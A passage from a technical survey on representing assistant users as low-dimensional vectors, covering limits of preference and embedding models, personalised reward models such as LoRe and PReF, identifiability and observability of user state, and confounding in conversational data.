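In *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*, Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre (2022) study a model in which users and items are points in space and users prefer nearer items. This is equivalent to an inner product plus a fixed bonus or penalty for each item, like Koren and colleagues' allowance for a film's general popularity, so it allows somewhat more rankings than an inner product alone. For five items in two dimensions, their formula allows at most 54 of the 120 possible rankings. The share falls quickly as items are added.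 With 20 items and five dimensions, it is less than one in 40,000.

A one-dimensional model of this kind can fail with only three people. Suppose one ranks three films a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and the third ranks them c, a, b. If the films lie on a line, the middle one can't be anyone's last choice, since one of the outer films is always further away. But each film is someone's last choice. Bogomolnaia and Laslier showed in 2007 that a cycle like this with k people and k items needs at least k − 1 dimensions. Thorburn and colleagues calculated that when rankings are random and there are far fewer dimensions than people or items, almost every population contains a cycle that the model can't fit.

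They also found that, in some cases, even the best possible model would put at least 7 per cent of pairs of items in the wrong order for a new person with a random ranking. The real error could be far larger.

Ohsaka and Togashi studied how recommenders behave when they have too few dimensions. With one dimension, a recommender can produce only two rankings, which in practice are most popular first and least popular first. The models they trained on records of films, songs and product reviews had more dimensions, but those with short vectors still leaned towards popular items. Accuracy kept improving up to roughly 1,000 dimensions on a set of about 20,000 films, and beyond that on a set of about 41,000 songs.

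Ohsaka and Togashi found that some of their models were almost equally accurate but differed greatly in how much of the catalogue they ever recommended. They also simulated a song recommender that repeatedly retrained on users' responses to its own suggestions. With 64 dimensions, it kept collecting data, but only about a small share of the songs. So a short vector can be accurate on average but serve people with unusual tastes badly, and data that the system collects itself may hide this.

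A system often needs only the few best items rather than a full ranking. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, study search engines that turn each document and each query into an embedding, a vector that a model computes to stand for a text, and return the documents with the highest inner products. They ask how many dimensions such an engine needs if there is to be a query for every possible set of k documents out of n. If all vectors have length one and each chosen document must beat every other by at least 2γ, then

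d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof uses a packing argument. If two sets each contain a document that the other lacks, their queries must rank those two documents in opposite orders, each by a clear margin, so the queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and a low-dimensional space can fit only a limited number of them. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, having a query for every pair requires at least 12 dimensions, and having one for every set of 100 requires at least 425.

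The result depends on the margin. Without one, four dimensions are enough to pick out any pair from any number of documents. Each document gets a different number t and the coordinates (t, t², t³, t⁴). For the pair at t = a and t = b, the polynomial −(t − a)²(t − b)² is zero at those two documents and negative at all the others. Apart from a constant, it is the inner product of its coefficients with the document's coordinates. The pair may score only minutely higher than the rest, so this construction relies on unlimited precision, as did writing the transcript as a decimal.

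Weller and colleagues also built a test, LIMIT, that resembles the problem of representing a user. Each document lists things that a fictional person likes, and each query asks who likes a particular thing, with exactly two people as the correct answer. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly to fit the answers, 12 dimensions were enough for a version with 46 people. But the embedding models they tested, with 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions, could not reliably rank both people in the top 20 of the 46. In the full version, with 50,000 people, the models struggled to rank even 20 per cent of the correct answers in the top 100. An embedding can therefore have enough dimensions to represent someone's likes without encoding them in a form that an inner product can recover.

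### Why the worst case may not apply

These limits apply when preferences can take any form. Thorburn and colleagues assume that all rankings are equally likely, and note that it is unclear how their results would change otherwise. Weller and colleagues assigned likes to people at random, but real likes tend to be correlated. If everyone judged films only by how serious and how quirky they were, two coordinates would be enough for a catalogue of any size, because nobody would hold the rankings that two coordinates can't represent.

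There are also far fewer people than possible rankings. Twenty films can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways, so all the people in the world could hold only a tiny fraction of those rankings. A model may therefore exclude nearly every ranking without excluding any that someone holds. This doesn't guarantee that a short vector will fit, since even three people's rankings can be impossible to represent on a line.

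An assistant has a practically unlimited number of possible replies, so any vector of fixed length can represent only a tiny fraction of the ways to rank them. A short vector can work only if people judge replies by a small number of shared features.

### Building each user's reward function from shared parts

Matrix factorisation needs other people's ratings of an item, but an assistant's replies are mostly new. Two methods from 2025 therefore compute a reply's vector from its text.

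Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start with an existing language model that turns a question and a reply into 4,096 numbers. From these, they learn K base scores that are the same for everyone. A user's reward function, which scores replies as that person would evaluate them, is a weighted sum of the base scores:

reward = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K.

The K weights form the user's vector, the K base scores form the reply's vector, and the reward is their inner product. K is called the rank. The training data consist of choices between two replies. The model assumes that a user chooses reply A over reply B with probability 1/(1 + e^−D), where D is A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73 per cent. For a new user, the system keeps the base scores fixed and learns only the K weights, so it should need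 only a few choices from that user.

LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If one base score measures length, LoRe can't represent a user who dislikes long replies by giving that score a negative weight. It needs another base score that rewards brevity, so the rank may overstate the number of ways people differ.

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on PRISM, a dataset of conversations, often about values, that 1,500 people in 75 countries had with 21 language models. They reported that LoRe predicted 71 per cent of choices, compared with 62.5 per cent for a single reward function shared by everyone. It did equally well for new users, using an average of fewer than four choices from each. However, a later study found that a fault in the data processing affected LoRe's published results.

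*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces the other method, PReF. PReF also gives each user a weighted sum of base scores, but it allows negative weights and trains a network to compute the scores. For each new user, it picks the questions whose answers it can predict with the least certainty. Fifteen answers to these questions were as informative as more than 40 answers to random ones.

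On PRISM, PReF improved little beyond six base scores. PReF needs many users to judge the same pair of replies, which PRISM's design prevents, so Shenfeld and colleagues had language models play the participants and supply the missing judgments. The six dimensions therefore describe how language models vary when they imitate people, and people's own preferences may need a different number. The tests also used 40 judgments per user, and more base scores might have helped with more data to fit the weights.

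Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 human volunteers, who each chose between two replies 30 times. The system learned from the first 15 choices, and the other 15 were between a personalised reply and GPT-4o's default. The volunteers preferred the personalised reply 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77). But this could have happened even if they all had the same tastes, as long as those tastes differed from GPT-4o's defaults. Ruling this out would have required the volunteers to also judge replies personalised for somebody else.

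### Separating shared tastes from individual ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, make a version of this comparison. They use the same kind of weighted sum as LoRe but split each user's weights in two:

user's weights = population weights + individual deviation.

The population weights are the same for everyone, and each user's choices determine that user's deviation from them. Weights can be negative, and a penalty discourages large values in either part. After fitting the model, the researchers set every deviation to zero and checked how much worse it predicted choices left out of the fitting. Any loss of accuracy would measure the benefit of having a vector for each user.

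They applied this to PRISM and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by 15,000 people in five countries. They took 200 people from Community Alignment who used English and had made at least 50 choices each (median 225). The starting model, which gives everyone the same scores, predicted 64 per cent of these people's unseen choices. The new method raised this to 67 per cent. Setting the deviations to zero changed the figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so nearly all of the gain came from a better estimate of what people liked in common.

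This held at every rank from 1 to 20, when the researchers removed the penalty on deviations, and when they looked only at people with more than 200 choices. For 60 people outside the training data, using five choices to learn a person's deviation lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points compared with using the population weights alone, and using 50 choices lowered it by about half a point. These small losses could be noise, but there was no sign of a gain. On PRISM, a direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to someone else.

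Because the method might be unable to find individual tastes, Eldagla and colleagues tested it on data with tastes they had built in. In one test, they invented 60 users with known likes and dislikes and had them all judge the same replies. In another, they divided the users in the real PRISM data into two groups and altered the numbers representing the replies so that the groups had opposite tastes. The table compares a single direction for everyone with a separate direction for each user.

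| Data | Choices predicted by one shared direction | Choices predicted by the user's own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Invented users | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with planted tastes | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM without planted tastes | 57% | 54% |

The method found the planted tastes easily, even with only 15 choices per user. Without planted tastes, a separate direction for each user did slightly worse than a shared one, presumably because it fitted noise in each user's few choices.

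Eldagla and colleagues also found the fault in LoRe's released code. The code stored the user's chosen reply as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the rejected reply. A model could therefore tell the two apart by the brackets. When they ran the code on the faulty data, it correctly predicted about 98 per cent of unseen choices. After they corrected the formatting, accuracy fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the starting model.

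The LoRe researchers confirmed to them in private correspondence that the fault had affected the published accuracies. How much is unclear, since the published PRISM figure was 71 per cent, not 98. Even so, the 71 per cent figure is no longer good evidence that a short vector of weights represents real differences between users.

### Why the individual terms added nothing

People may want much the same things from an assistant. The population weights worked as well for new users as for those in the training data, which fits this explanation. But the shared model still mispredicted a third of the choices in Community Alignment. Some of those errors must come from people choosing carelessly or between replies they liked equally, and some may reflect individual taste. Asking the same people to make the same choices again would help separate the two. If they usually repeat the choices that the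 model gets wrong, some of its errors reflect individual taste.

Another possibility is that there were too few choices per person. After the researchers set aside data for tuning and testing, the median Community Alignment user had about 135 choices left. Suppose someone's taste for humour makes them choose the funnier reply 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. The standard error of that percentage is about 4 points with 135 choices, so the taste is barely distinguishable from chance, and 13 points with 15 choices, which is too large to detect the taste at all.

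The planted tastes don't settle this, because they were strong and simple. The altered PRISM data had only two groups with opposite tastes, so the model could learn the direction of disagreement from everyone and then only had to learn each user's side. The invented users were meant to vary on ten features, but a model with a single base score and positive or negative weights still predicted 89 per cent of their choices, so they too fell mostly into two opposed camps. Both tests show that the method can find one large division among users, but not that it can find many small tastes that differ from person to person. Even among the invented users, it matched only about half to the right set of tastes.

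People may also differ in ways that a weighted sum of these scores can't capture. For example, Ana might want short answers about code and long ones about her health, while Ben wants the reverse. If the model has a single direction for length, both have an average preference of zero and look identical. The model could distinguish them only if the numbers it starts from have separate directions for length in code and length in health advice. Those numbers come from a language model trained to score replies the same way for everyone, so they may leave out much of what people disagree about. Eldagla and colleagues tried only this source.

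The data seem to rule out a large, simple division of taste in either dataset, at least in the features this language model records. Eldagla and colleagues note that the data don't rule out weaker or more conditional tastes. The result is still discouraging for a designer, because none of the individual dimensions improved prediction with these data and this method.

Ohsaka and Togashi's results show that films are different, and the data may explain part of the contrast. Recommender data contain many ratings of the same film, but people in PRISM have their own conversations and hardly ever judge the same replies. Shenfeld and colleagues consider this lack of overlap a basic obstacle to learning base scores from human data, and they call for a large dataset in which people judge the same replies.

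### Differences between people and changes within them

All these datasets compare users with one another, and the models give each user one set of weights for the whole period. Neither measures how anyone changed. The number of dimensions on which people differ can be larger or smaller than the number on which they change over time.

Suppose two users start at (0, 1) and (0, −1). They differ only in the second coordinate, so that coordinate is enough to model their choices. If a year with an assistant moves them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), only the first coordinate changes. Comparing the two users with each other would miss that coordinate both before and after the year. Trust might behave like this if an assistant made everyone more trusting by the same amount. People can also differ in ways that an assistant won't change, such as their native language.

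So the null result for individual terms doesn't rule out that assistants change users' preferences. If all users came to like flattery more, their deviations could stay at zero while the population weights changed. To find out how many dimensions the change needs, researchers would have to give the same people comparable choices before and after months of use, then analyse the differences between each person's two sets of weights. The choices also don't determine the weights uniquely, because many sets of base scores and weights fit them equally well.

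### Beliefs

The counting argument applies to beliefs with a small change. Suppose a user agrees with a proposition whenever the inner product of their vector and the proposition's is positive. Each proposition divides the space of users with a plane through the origin, and the formula that gave 92 regions counts the possible combinations of views. Hackenburg and colleagues' study used ten policies, which gives 1,024 combinations of agreement and disagreement. Two dimensions allow 20 of these, three allow 92, and five allow exactly half, while all 1,024 require ten dimensions.

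Representing degrees of confidence can require even more dimensions. Ten probabilities are enough to describe someone's confidence in ten unrelated claims. If the claims are connected, so that learning one should change the person's confidence in others, a complete description may need a probability for every combination of true and false claims. There are 1,024 combinations, and their probabilities sum to 1, so the description takes 1,023 numbers. As with preferences, a short vector can work only if most of these combinations don't occur or don't matter.

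Philip Converse's essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) is the classic evidence that people's political opinions lack low-dimensional structure. Converse found that ordinary Americans' positions on one issue did not predict their positions on another well, while the positions of candidates for Congress were much more strongly correlated. Many people also gave different answers when interviewers asked the same question again two years later, and Converse concluded that some of them had no real opinion on it.

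How many dimensions this implies depends on how much of the inconsistency is noise. Suppose that people's true positions on any two of ten issues have a correlation of 0.8, but half the variation in each answer comes from misreading the question, guessing or passing moods. The correlation between answers will then be only 0.4. A single number could account for 82 per cent of the variation in people's true positions across the ten issues, but only 46 per cent of the variation in their answers. A survey that asks each question once can therefore make opinions look less correlated than they are. Converse's comparison also suggests that the number of dimensions needed differs between people, with a few dimensions describing a politician better than they describe most voters.

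Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic Embedding Space Based on Large Language Models for Modelling Human Beliefs*, used records of online debates to fine-tune a language model so that beliefs which the same people tend to hold have nearby embeddings. A person's position in this space, computed from the beliefs they had already expressed, helped predict which side they would take in a new debate. This is evidence that beliefs on many subjects share some structure, but it doesn't show that a few coordinates are enough, because such embeddings typically have hundreds. People who choose to argue online may also have more consistent opinions than most, as Converse's candidates did.

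The embedding is computed from the words of a belief, so it can assign a position even to a belief that nobody else holds, such as a user's suspicion that their sister resents them. But the position depends on what people with similar beliefs tend to think, so it is little help in judging whether this user has good reason for the suspicion or would drop it after one conversation with the sister.

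Predicting someone's view from their other views is also different from predicting how that view will change. If a few numbers determined a person's opinions, an assistant that changed their mind about one policy should also shift, by predictable amounts, their views on related policies that the conversation never mentioned. A persuasion experiment could test this by asking about those policies before and after the conversation.

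## Can the state be recovered from what the user says and does?

Even if a short vector can represent a user, an assistant has to infer it from what the user types, picks and complains about. A state is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. Four things can prevent this: arbitrary coordinates, parts of the state that never affect the user's feedback, questions that change the person answering them, and the way real conversations come about.

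### Arbitrary coordinates

Matrix factorisation learns user vectors and item vectors together, and the ratings alone don't determine either. Let M be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, M⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace every user vector p with Mp and every item vector q with (M⁻¹)ᵀq, where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. The new affinity is

(Mp) · ((M⁻¹)ᵀq) = pᵀMᵀ(M⁻¹)ᵀq = pᵀ(M⁻¹M)ᵀq = p · q,

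so no predicted affinity changes.

The user at (−0.8, 0.3) dislikes serious films and mildly likes quirky ones. If M replaces each user's first coordinate with the sum of the two, this user moves to (−0.5, 0.3). Subtracting each film's first coordinate from its second then keeps every affinity the same. The silly comedy at (−0.9, 0.2) moves to (−0.9, 1.1), and its affinity is 0.45 + 0.33 = 0.78, as before. The tragedy at (0.9, 0.2) moves to (0.9, −0.7), and its affinity is still −0.66. The two films, which were equally quirky before the change, are now at opposite ends of the second coordinate, and we couldn't tell from any rating which version is right.

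The affinities are still identified, as is everything that follows from them, including each user's ranking of the items and the smallest number of coordinates that can reproduce the ratings. Straight-line relations are also identified, so a user whose vector lies midway between those of two others will do so in any coordinates. But distances, angles and the meaning of each coordinate are not identified.

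The distance a user's vector moves depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose an assistant moves one user's vector by (0.1, 0) and another's by (0, 0.1), so both move the same distance. If we multiply every user's first coordinate by 10 and divide every item's by 10, all the affinities stay the same, but the first user has now moved ten times as far as the second. To claim that the assistant changed one person more than another, we therefore need a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates, such as the average change in affinity over a stated list of items.

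Koren and colleagues penalize long vectors, which removes some of this freedom and leaves only rotations and reflections. These preserve distances, but the distances then depend partly on the penalty, and a rotation can still mix seriousness with quirkiness.

More data can't remove the ambiguity, even if every user rates every item, and neither can choosing the items at random. What does work is to fix the vectors of d items that point in independent directions, for example by having people score those films for seriousness and quirkiness. Direct questions can do the same job for an assistant. A designer could stipulate that agreement with "I check what the assistant tells me" measures the trust coordinate and nothing else. This gives the coordinate a label, though the question might still be a poor measure of trust. (Beliefs and utilities have a similar ambiguity, since different combinations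 of the two can produce the same choices.)

### Parts of the state that never show

A user's feedback may depend on only part of their state. Suppose a programmer's state consists of a taste for terse, technical replies and a level of programming skill. Each month the programmer rates the assistant's terse replies, and the rating equals the taste. The taste stays constant, while the skill falls by 10 per cent a month because the assistant writes all the code:

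next taste = taste
next skill = 0.9 × skill
rating = taste

Control theorists use an observability matrix to check whether feedback can reveal a state like this. Its first row shows how the current rating depends on current taste and skill, which is (1, 0). Its second row shows how next month's rating depends on current taste and skill. Next month's rating equals next month's taste, which equals today's, so this row is also (1, 0). The matrix is

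[[1, 0], [1, 0]].

The observability matrix has rank 1, meaning it has only one independent row. Recovering both taste and skill requires a rank of 2, so the ratings can't reveal skill. An expert and a beginner with the same taste would always give identical ratings. Adding rows for later months doesn't help, because in a linear system with n variables, every row after the nth is a combination of the first n. The result is the same if taste affects skill, because skill still doesn't affect the ratings, either directly or through taste.

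Now suppose that skill affects later taste, because people who program well gradually come to prefer terse replies:

next taste = taste + 0.2 × skill.

Next month's rating now depends on both variables, so the second row is (1, 0.2) and the matrix becomes [[1, 0], [1, 0.2]], which has rank 2. If the programmer gives a rating of 0.5 one month and 0.6 the next, their skill in the first month was (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.2 = 0.5.

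Rank shows whether the state can be recovered, but not how precisely. If each rating is typically off by 0.1, the difference between two ratings is off by about 0.14. Dividing by the link of 0.2 gives an error of about 0.7 in the skill, which is larger than the skill itself. If the link were 0.02, the error would be about 7. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the size of the link and that skill is what changed the ratings. Growing impatience could produce the same rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

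When the rank is too low, collecting more ratings doesn't help. Choosing replies at random doesn't help either if reactions to all of them depend only on taste. A test of skill solves the problem by adding the row (0, 1). Liu and colleagues used such tests, as did Shen and Tamkin. An assistant could do something similar by asking the user to try writing a piece of code before it helps. Asking users how well they can program is less reliable, because the answer also reflects their self-image.

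### Questions that change the answer

Under biased assimilation, each item a user rates also changes the user's state, so each rating reflects a slightly different state. Take a user whose state is (0.6, 0.8), with a step size of 0.5. If the system shows the item (1, 0) and then the item (0, 1), the user rates them 0.60 and 0.66. In the opposite order, the user rates (0, 1) at 0.80 and (1, 0) at 0.45. The same user seems to like the two items about equally in the first order, but to like (0, 1) almost twice as much as (1, 0) in the second.

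Dean and Morgenstern show that a user's ratings can still contain information about the starting vector. Suppose the items shown span the space, meaning that no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Then the function from the starting vector to the sequence of ratings is locally invertible at every starting vector (Proposition 10), so no other starting vector nearby would have produced the same ratings.

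The proof compares the user with a second user whose starting vector differs by a tiny amount v. Both vectors have length one, so v must be perpendicular to the starting vector, apart from a negligible error. If the two users give the first item the same rating, v is also perpendicular to that item. The update then adds the same multiple of the item to both vectors, so it only rescales their difference v. The new vector is a mixture of the old one and the item, so v is perpendicular to it too, and the same argument applies to each later item. If the two users give every item the same rating, v is therefore perpendicular to every item, and if the items span the space, v must be zero.

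The result assumes that the system knows every item's vector, the update rule and the step size, and that the ratings contain no noise. The items must also span the space, which requires at least as many items as dimensions, so recovering a vector of 256 numbers would take at least 256 suitably different messages.

For this rule, a short calculation shows that a very different starting vector could not give the same ratings, which local invertibility alone does not establish. When a user gives a rating y, the vector's length just before rescaling is √(1 + (2η + η²)y²), where η is the step size, so the system can calculate the length from the rating and undo the rescaling. In the example, a rating of 0.60 gives a length of 1.204. Multiplying the second rating, 0.664, by 1.204 gives 0.80, the user's original affinity for that item. Each rating yields one linear equation for the starting vector,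 and enough independent equations have a single solution.

But the recovered affinity depends heavily on which update rule the system assumes. If it assumed that showing items has no effect, it would take the original affinity to be 0.66. If it assumed mere exposure at a rate of 0.4, it would get 0.664 / 0.6 = 1.11. Noise can also distort an estimate of the step size. If the true value were 0.5 and the system estimated it from these two ratings, an error of up to 0.1 in the second could put the estimate anywhere from 0.12 to 0.95. Dean and Morgenstern leave both noisy ratings and unknown update rules to future work.

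### Learning how messages change the user

Later research has taken up both problems, using a different family of update rules. Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, study a system of the form

next p = Ap + Bq + noise
reaction = q · Cp + noise

where p is the user's state and q is the message. The matrix A describes how the state carries over, B how a message moves it, and C how the message and the state combine to produce a reaction. The observations are "bilinear" because the reaction multiplies message by state. All three matrices are unknown.

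Mere exposure fits this form. At a rate of 0.4, the next p is 0.6p + 0.4q, so today's state is 0.4 times the last item, plus 0.24 times the one before, plus 0.144 times the one before that, and so on, plus what remains of the starting taste. The user's affinity for today's item is then a weighted sum of that item's similarities to past items. In the general model, matrices replace these weights, with CB for the last message, CAB for the one before and CA²B for the one before that. The user's reaction is linear in these matrices, called Markov parameters, so ordinary least squares can estimate them without first finding the state.

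Sattar and colleagues prove that the error in these tables shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of messages, so halving it takes about four times as many messages. This holds for a single user's history if the following conditions are met:

- The system is stable, meaning that the effect of any message eventually fades away.
- The noise averages zero and is independent from one message to the next.
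- The messages are random, independent of one another, bounded in size and equally varied in every direction.

Stability is a strong condition for a model of people. It fits the political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, which had mostly returned to where they started within months, but it excludes any message that changes someone permanently. It also makes the starting taste fade. With mere exposure at a rate of 0.4, only 0.6 per cent of it remains after ten messages. This method therefore recovers the rule but loses the starting taste, which Dean and Morgenstern recover by taking the rule as known.

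The method also needs a lot of data. If each message has m features and the analyst tracks the effects of the last L messages, the method has to estimate m²L unknown numbers. One simulation with three features and a history of 50 messages had 450 unknowns. The error peaked at 500 messages, when there were only just as many usable observations as unknowns, and fell steadily after that. With 256 features and a history of ten messages, the method would have 655,360 unknowns. A user who sent 20 messages a day would need about 90 years to supply one observation per unknown.

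This method's limit does not apply to every possible method. If the state has only five dimensions, the matrices A, B and C contain 2,585 numbers in total, so an estimator that used the low dimension might need far less data. Pooling data across users would also help if the same matrices applied to everyone.

The method can recover the matrices A, B and C from the tables only if the messages can move every part of the state and the observability matrix has full rank. It therefore can't find the programmer's hidden skill in the rank-1 example. Even when both conditions hold, it recovers the matrices only up to a change of coordinates.

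Several papers have since improved or extended these results. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) uses messages whose features are each +1 or −1 at random. Raising the confidence level from 99 to 99.99 per cent makes the 2024 error bound ten times as large, but makes the new bound at most 1.4 times as large. The paper's algorithm first sends random messages to estimate the tables, then commits to the sequence of messages that should earn the most reward.

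Choi and colleagues also show that the tables alone are enough to choose this sequence. An assistant could therefore learn how to get the reactions it wants without identifying the user's state. It would meet the standard of predicting how people respond to new sequences of messages, but nobody could tell from the tables whether it had changed people's trust or their tastes.

Random messages burden the user. *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics* (Hwang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces this burden by choosing messages adaptively, in blocks. The algorithm tracks which parameter values are still plausible and picks the block that would do best if the most favourable of them were true. The reward lost, compared with the best sequence planned in advance, grows with √T instead of T^(2/3), where T is the number of messages. For a million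 messages, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. So a system can learn from messages that aren't random, but an algorithm designed to maximize reward won't necessarily learn about parts of the user that don't affect reward.

In all these models, a given message shifts every user's state by the same amount in the same direction. *Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) allows the effect of a message to depend on the user's current state. This surely happens when the same argument persuades one person and annoys another. The error still shrinks like 1/√T, but the number of unknowns grows exponentially with the length of the history, because each message can alter the effects of all the earlier ones. With three features and a history of ten messages, there are about a million unknowns for each kind of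 feedback, compared with 90 in the simpler model.

In the tutorial *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity*, Sattar, Jedra and colleagues (2026) bring this work together and extend the simpler model to several kinds of feedback at once, again with an error of about 1/√T. They believe that carefully designed messages could avoid the exponential growth, but this hasn't been proven. It is also unknown whether the results for bilinear observations extend to systems in which the effects of messages don't fade.

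Biased assimilation fits neither family of models. The simpler family can't represent a message that attracts people who like it and repels people who don't. The more general family can make a message's effect depend on the state, but its feedback doesn't multiply the message by the state, and it doesn't rescale the vector. As a result, Dean and Morgenstern's model still has no guarantee of this kind for noisy ratings and an unknown step size.

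Direct questions are messages too, so they may change the user's state. For example, asking someone whether they have considered leaving their job may give them the idea. More data and randomised messages can account for these effects, provided that the true update rule belongs to the assumed family. Direct questions help most when their effect on the user is small or already known.

### Data from real conversations

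An assistant doesn't choose its messages at random. Suppose half of 1,000 users are anxious, and the assistant reassures 80 per cent of the anxious users and 20 per cent of the calm ones. A week later, 60 per cent of the anxious users and 20 per cent of the calm ones come back for reassurance, whether or not the assistant reassured them the first time.

| First reply | Anxious users | Calm users | Users who come back |
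|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring | 400 | 100 | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Not reassuring | 100 | 400 | 140 of 500 (28%) |

Reassurance appears to make people 24 percentage points more likely to return, although by construction it has no effect. Collecting more records would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. Dean and Morgenstern, citing Schmit and Riquelme (2018), mention the same danger for recommenders. If a recommender ignores how it selected the items that people rated, its estimates may never converge to the true values.

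If the assistant had decided by coin toss whether to reassure each user, about 40 per cent of each group would have come back. Analysts can sometimes estimate the effect of a reply without random assignment by comparing users with the same history who received different replies. An assistant's choices depend on what is in its records, so in principle those records contain what an analyst needs to adjust for. But long conversations hardly ever match, and if an assistant always responds to a given history in the same way, there are no different replies to compare.

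The 2024 results don't solve this problem. Sattar and colleagues prove an error bound for any fixed sequence of messages, random or not, and describe it as valid however the data were collected. But the proof averages over the noise while holding the messages fixed, which works only if the messages don't depend on earlier noise. An assistant violates this condition because it reacts to everything the user says, including remarks that come from a passing mood.

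An assistant that always acts on its best guess may also stop learning. The tutorial by Sattar and colleagues gives an example in which the state is a single number and each message has two components, one that only changes the state and one that only reveals it. Using the revealing component takes effort, so a controller that treats its current estimate as the truth always sets that component to zero and never observes anything. Similarly, a tutoring assistant that only explained things and never quizzed the student might never find out what the student could do.

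A controller can avoid this trap by accounting for the uncertainty in its estimate of the state. In simulations by Cao and colleagues (2026), which the tutorial reports, such a controller chose inputs that revealed more about the state. This cut total costs by up to about 40 per cent compared with a controller that treated its estimate as correct.

Users also limit what an assistant can learn, because they tend to return to the same topics. If someone asks only about Python, their messages don't span the latent space, and the assistant may learn nothing about their other tastes from their reactions. Small variations in topic help only a little. Suppose the system can show only the items (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), and that showing them doesn't change the user. To estimate the user's second coordinate, it has to divide the small difference between two ratings by 0.1, which makes the error about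 14 times as large. It would need about 200 such pairs to match the precision of a single rating of (0, 1).

Randomising the assistant's replies can do little about this, because the replies have to stay on the user's topic. An assistant can't answer a question about Python with a remark about divorce, for example. It can ask directly about other topics, if the user is willing to answer.

Between sessions, users read the news, talk to friends and practise things on their own. The models treat these influences as noise that averages to zero, but a month of news coverage may shift many users in the same direction. An outside event may also prompt the conversation. For example, someone who has just started seeing a dietitian may ask an assistant about food. If their eating habits then change, the transcript can't show how much of the change was due to the dietitian.

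Randomising the assistant's messages separates their average effect from other influences on users, because those influences are the same, on average, for people who receive different messages. Randomisation doesn't reveal a particular user's current state, which may have changed since the last session. The assistant has to ask again to learn that, and a longer transcript doesn't help if it never mentions what happened between sessions.

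Stable differences between users can be mistaken for changes within them. Suppose Cara has always liked short replies and Dev has always liked long ones, and the assistant learned this early and gave each of them what they like. In the records, people who receive more short replies also like them more. A model of mere exposure, in which receiving short replies makes a user like them more, would fit these records well but would be wrong, because neither user's taste has changed.

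More data from each user, especially from their first few sessions, can help separate stable tastes from the effects of exposure. If Cara liked short replies as much on the first day as she does now, exposure can't explain her taste. But this comparison requires an estimate of each person's stable tastes, and Eldagla and colleagues found that terms for individual users didn't improve their predictions, even for people with more than 200 choices. Asking users about their tastes before the assistant starts adapting would provide a baseline. Giving users short or long replies at random for a month would test the effect of exposure directly.

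A randomised comparison between users still gives only an average effect. To estimate the effect on Cara, the assistant would have to vary its replies to her repeatedly and compare her reactions. That works well if each reply's effect fades, as the theorems on bilinear observations require. It works badly for a lasting change, such as losing faith in her own judgment, because the assistant can't return her to her earlier state and try a different reply.

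## Did the user's preference change, or their belief?

Ruth and Martin have the same illness, and each asks an assistant about two treatments. Both believe that treatment A works with probability 0.8 and treatment B with probability 0.5. Both prefer A, although it has side effects and B has none. The assistant then tells Ruth that A works with probability only 0.3, and she switches to B. Martin hears no new figure, but he starts to mind A's side effects more and also switches to B. Later the assistant corrects the 0.3 figure, telling both of them that A works with probability 0.8. Ruth goes back to A, but Martin stays with B because he already believed the 0.8 figure when he switched.

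In decision theory, the expected utility of an option is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility, meaning how good it is for the person. Suppose a cure is worth 10 to both patients and A's side effects cost them 1. The expected utility of A is then 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, and that of B is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If affinity for a treatment is its expected utility, the story looks like this:

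| | Believed chance that A works | Cost of A's side effects | Affinity for A | Affinity for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruth after the 0.3 figure | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Martin after minding side effects more | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Ruth after the correction | 0.8 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Martin after the correction | 0.8 | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Once both have switched, Ruth and Martin have identical affinities, so any vector a system computes from them is also identical. The same message then changes Ruth's affinities but not Martin's. A sufficient state has to predict responses to any future message, so a vector of affinities is not sufficient for these two patients.

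### How a taste vector absorbs a false belief

In this example, each affinity is the inner product of a patient's weights and a treatment's vector. Each vector lists the treatment's chance of a cure and its side effects, so A is (0.8, 1) and B is (0.5, 0). Both patients start with the weights (10, −1). Martin's weights then change to (10, −6). Ruth's weights stay the same, but A's vector as she sees it changes from (0.8, 1) to (0.3, 1).

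Matrix factorisation and biased assimilation represent each item by the same vector for every user, so they can account for Ruth's switch only by changing her weights. With A fixed at (0.8, 1), the new weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy 0.8w₁ + w₂ = 2 and 0.5w₁ = 5. The only solution is (10, −6), which is Martin's vector and would mean that Ruth has come to hate side effects.

That conclusion leads to wrong predictions about other treatments. Suppose a treatment C works with probability 0.7 and has the same side effects as A. Ruth's affinity for C is 7 − 1 = 6, so she would choose it over B. Martin's is 7 − 6 = 1, so he would not. The system predicts an affinity of 1 for both.

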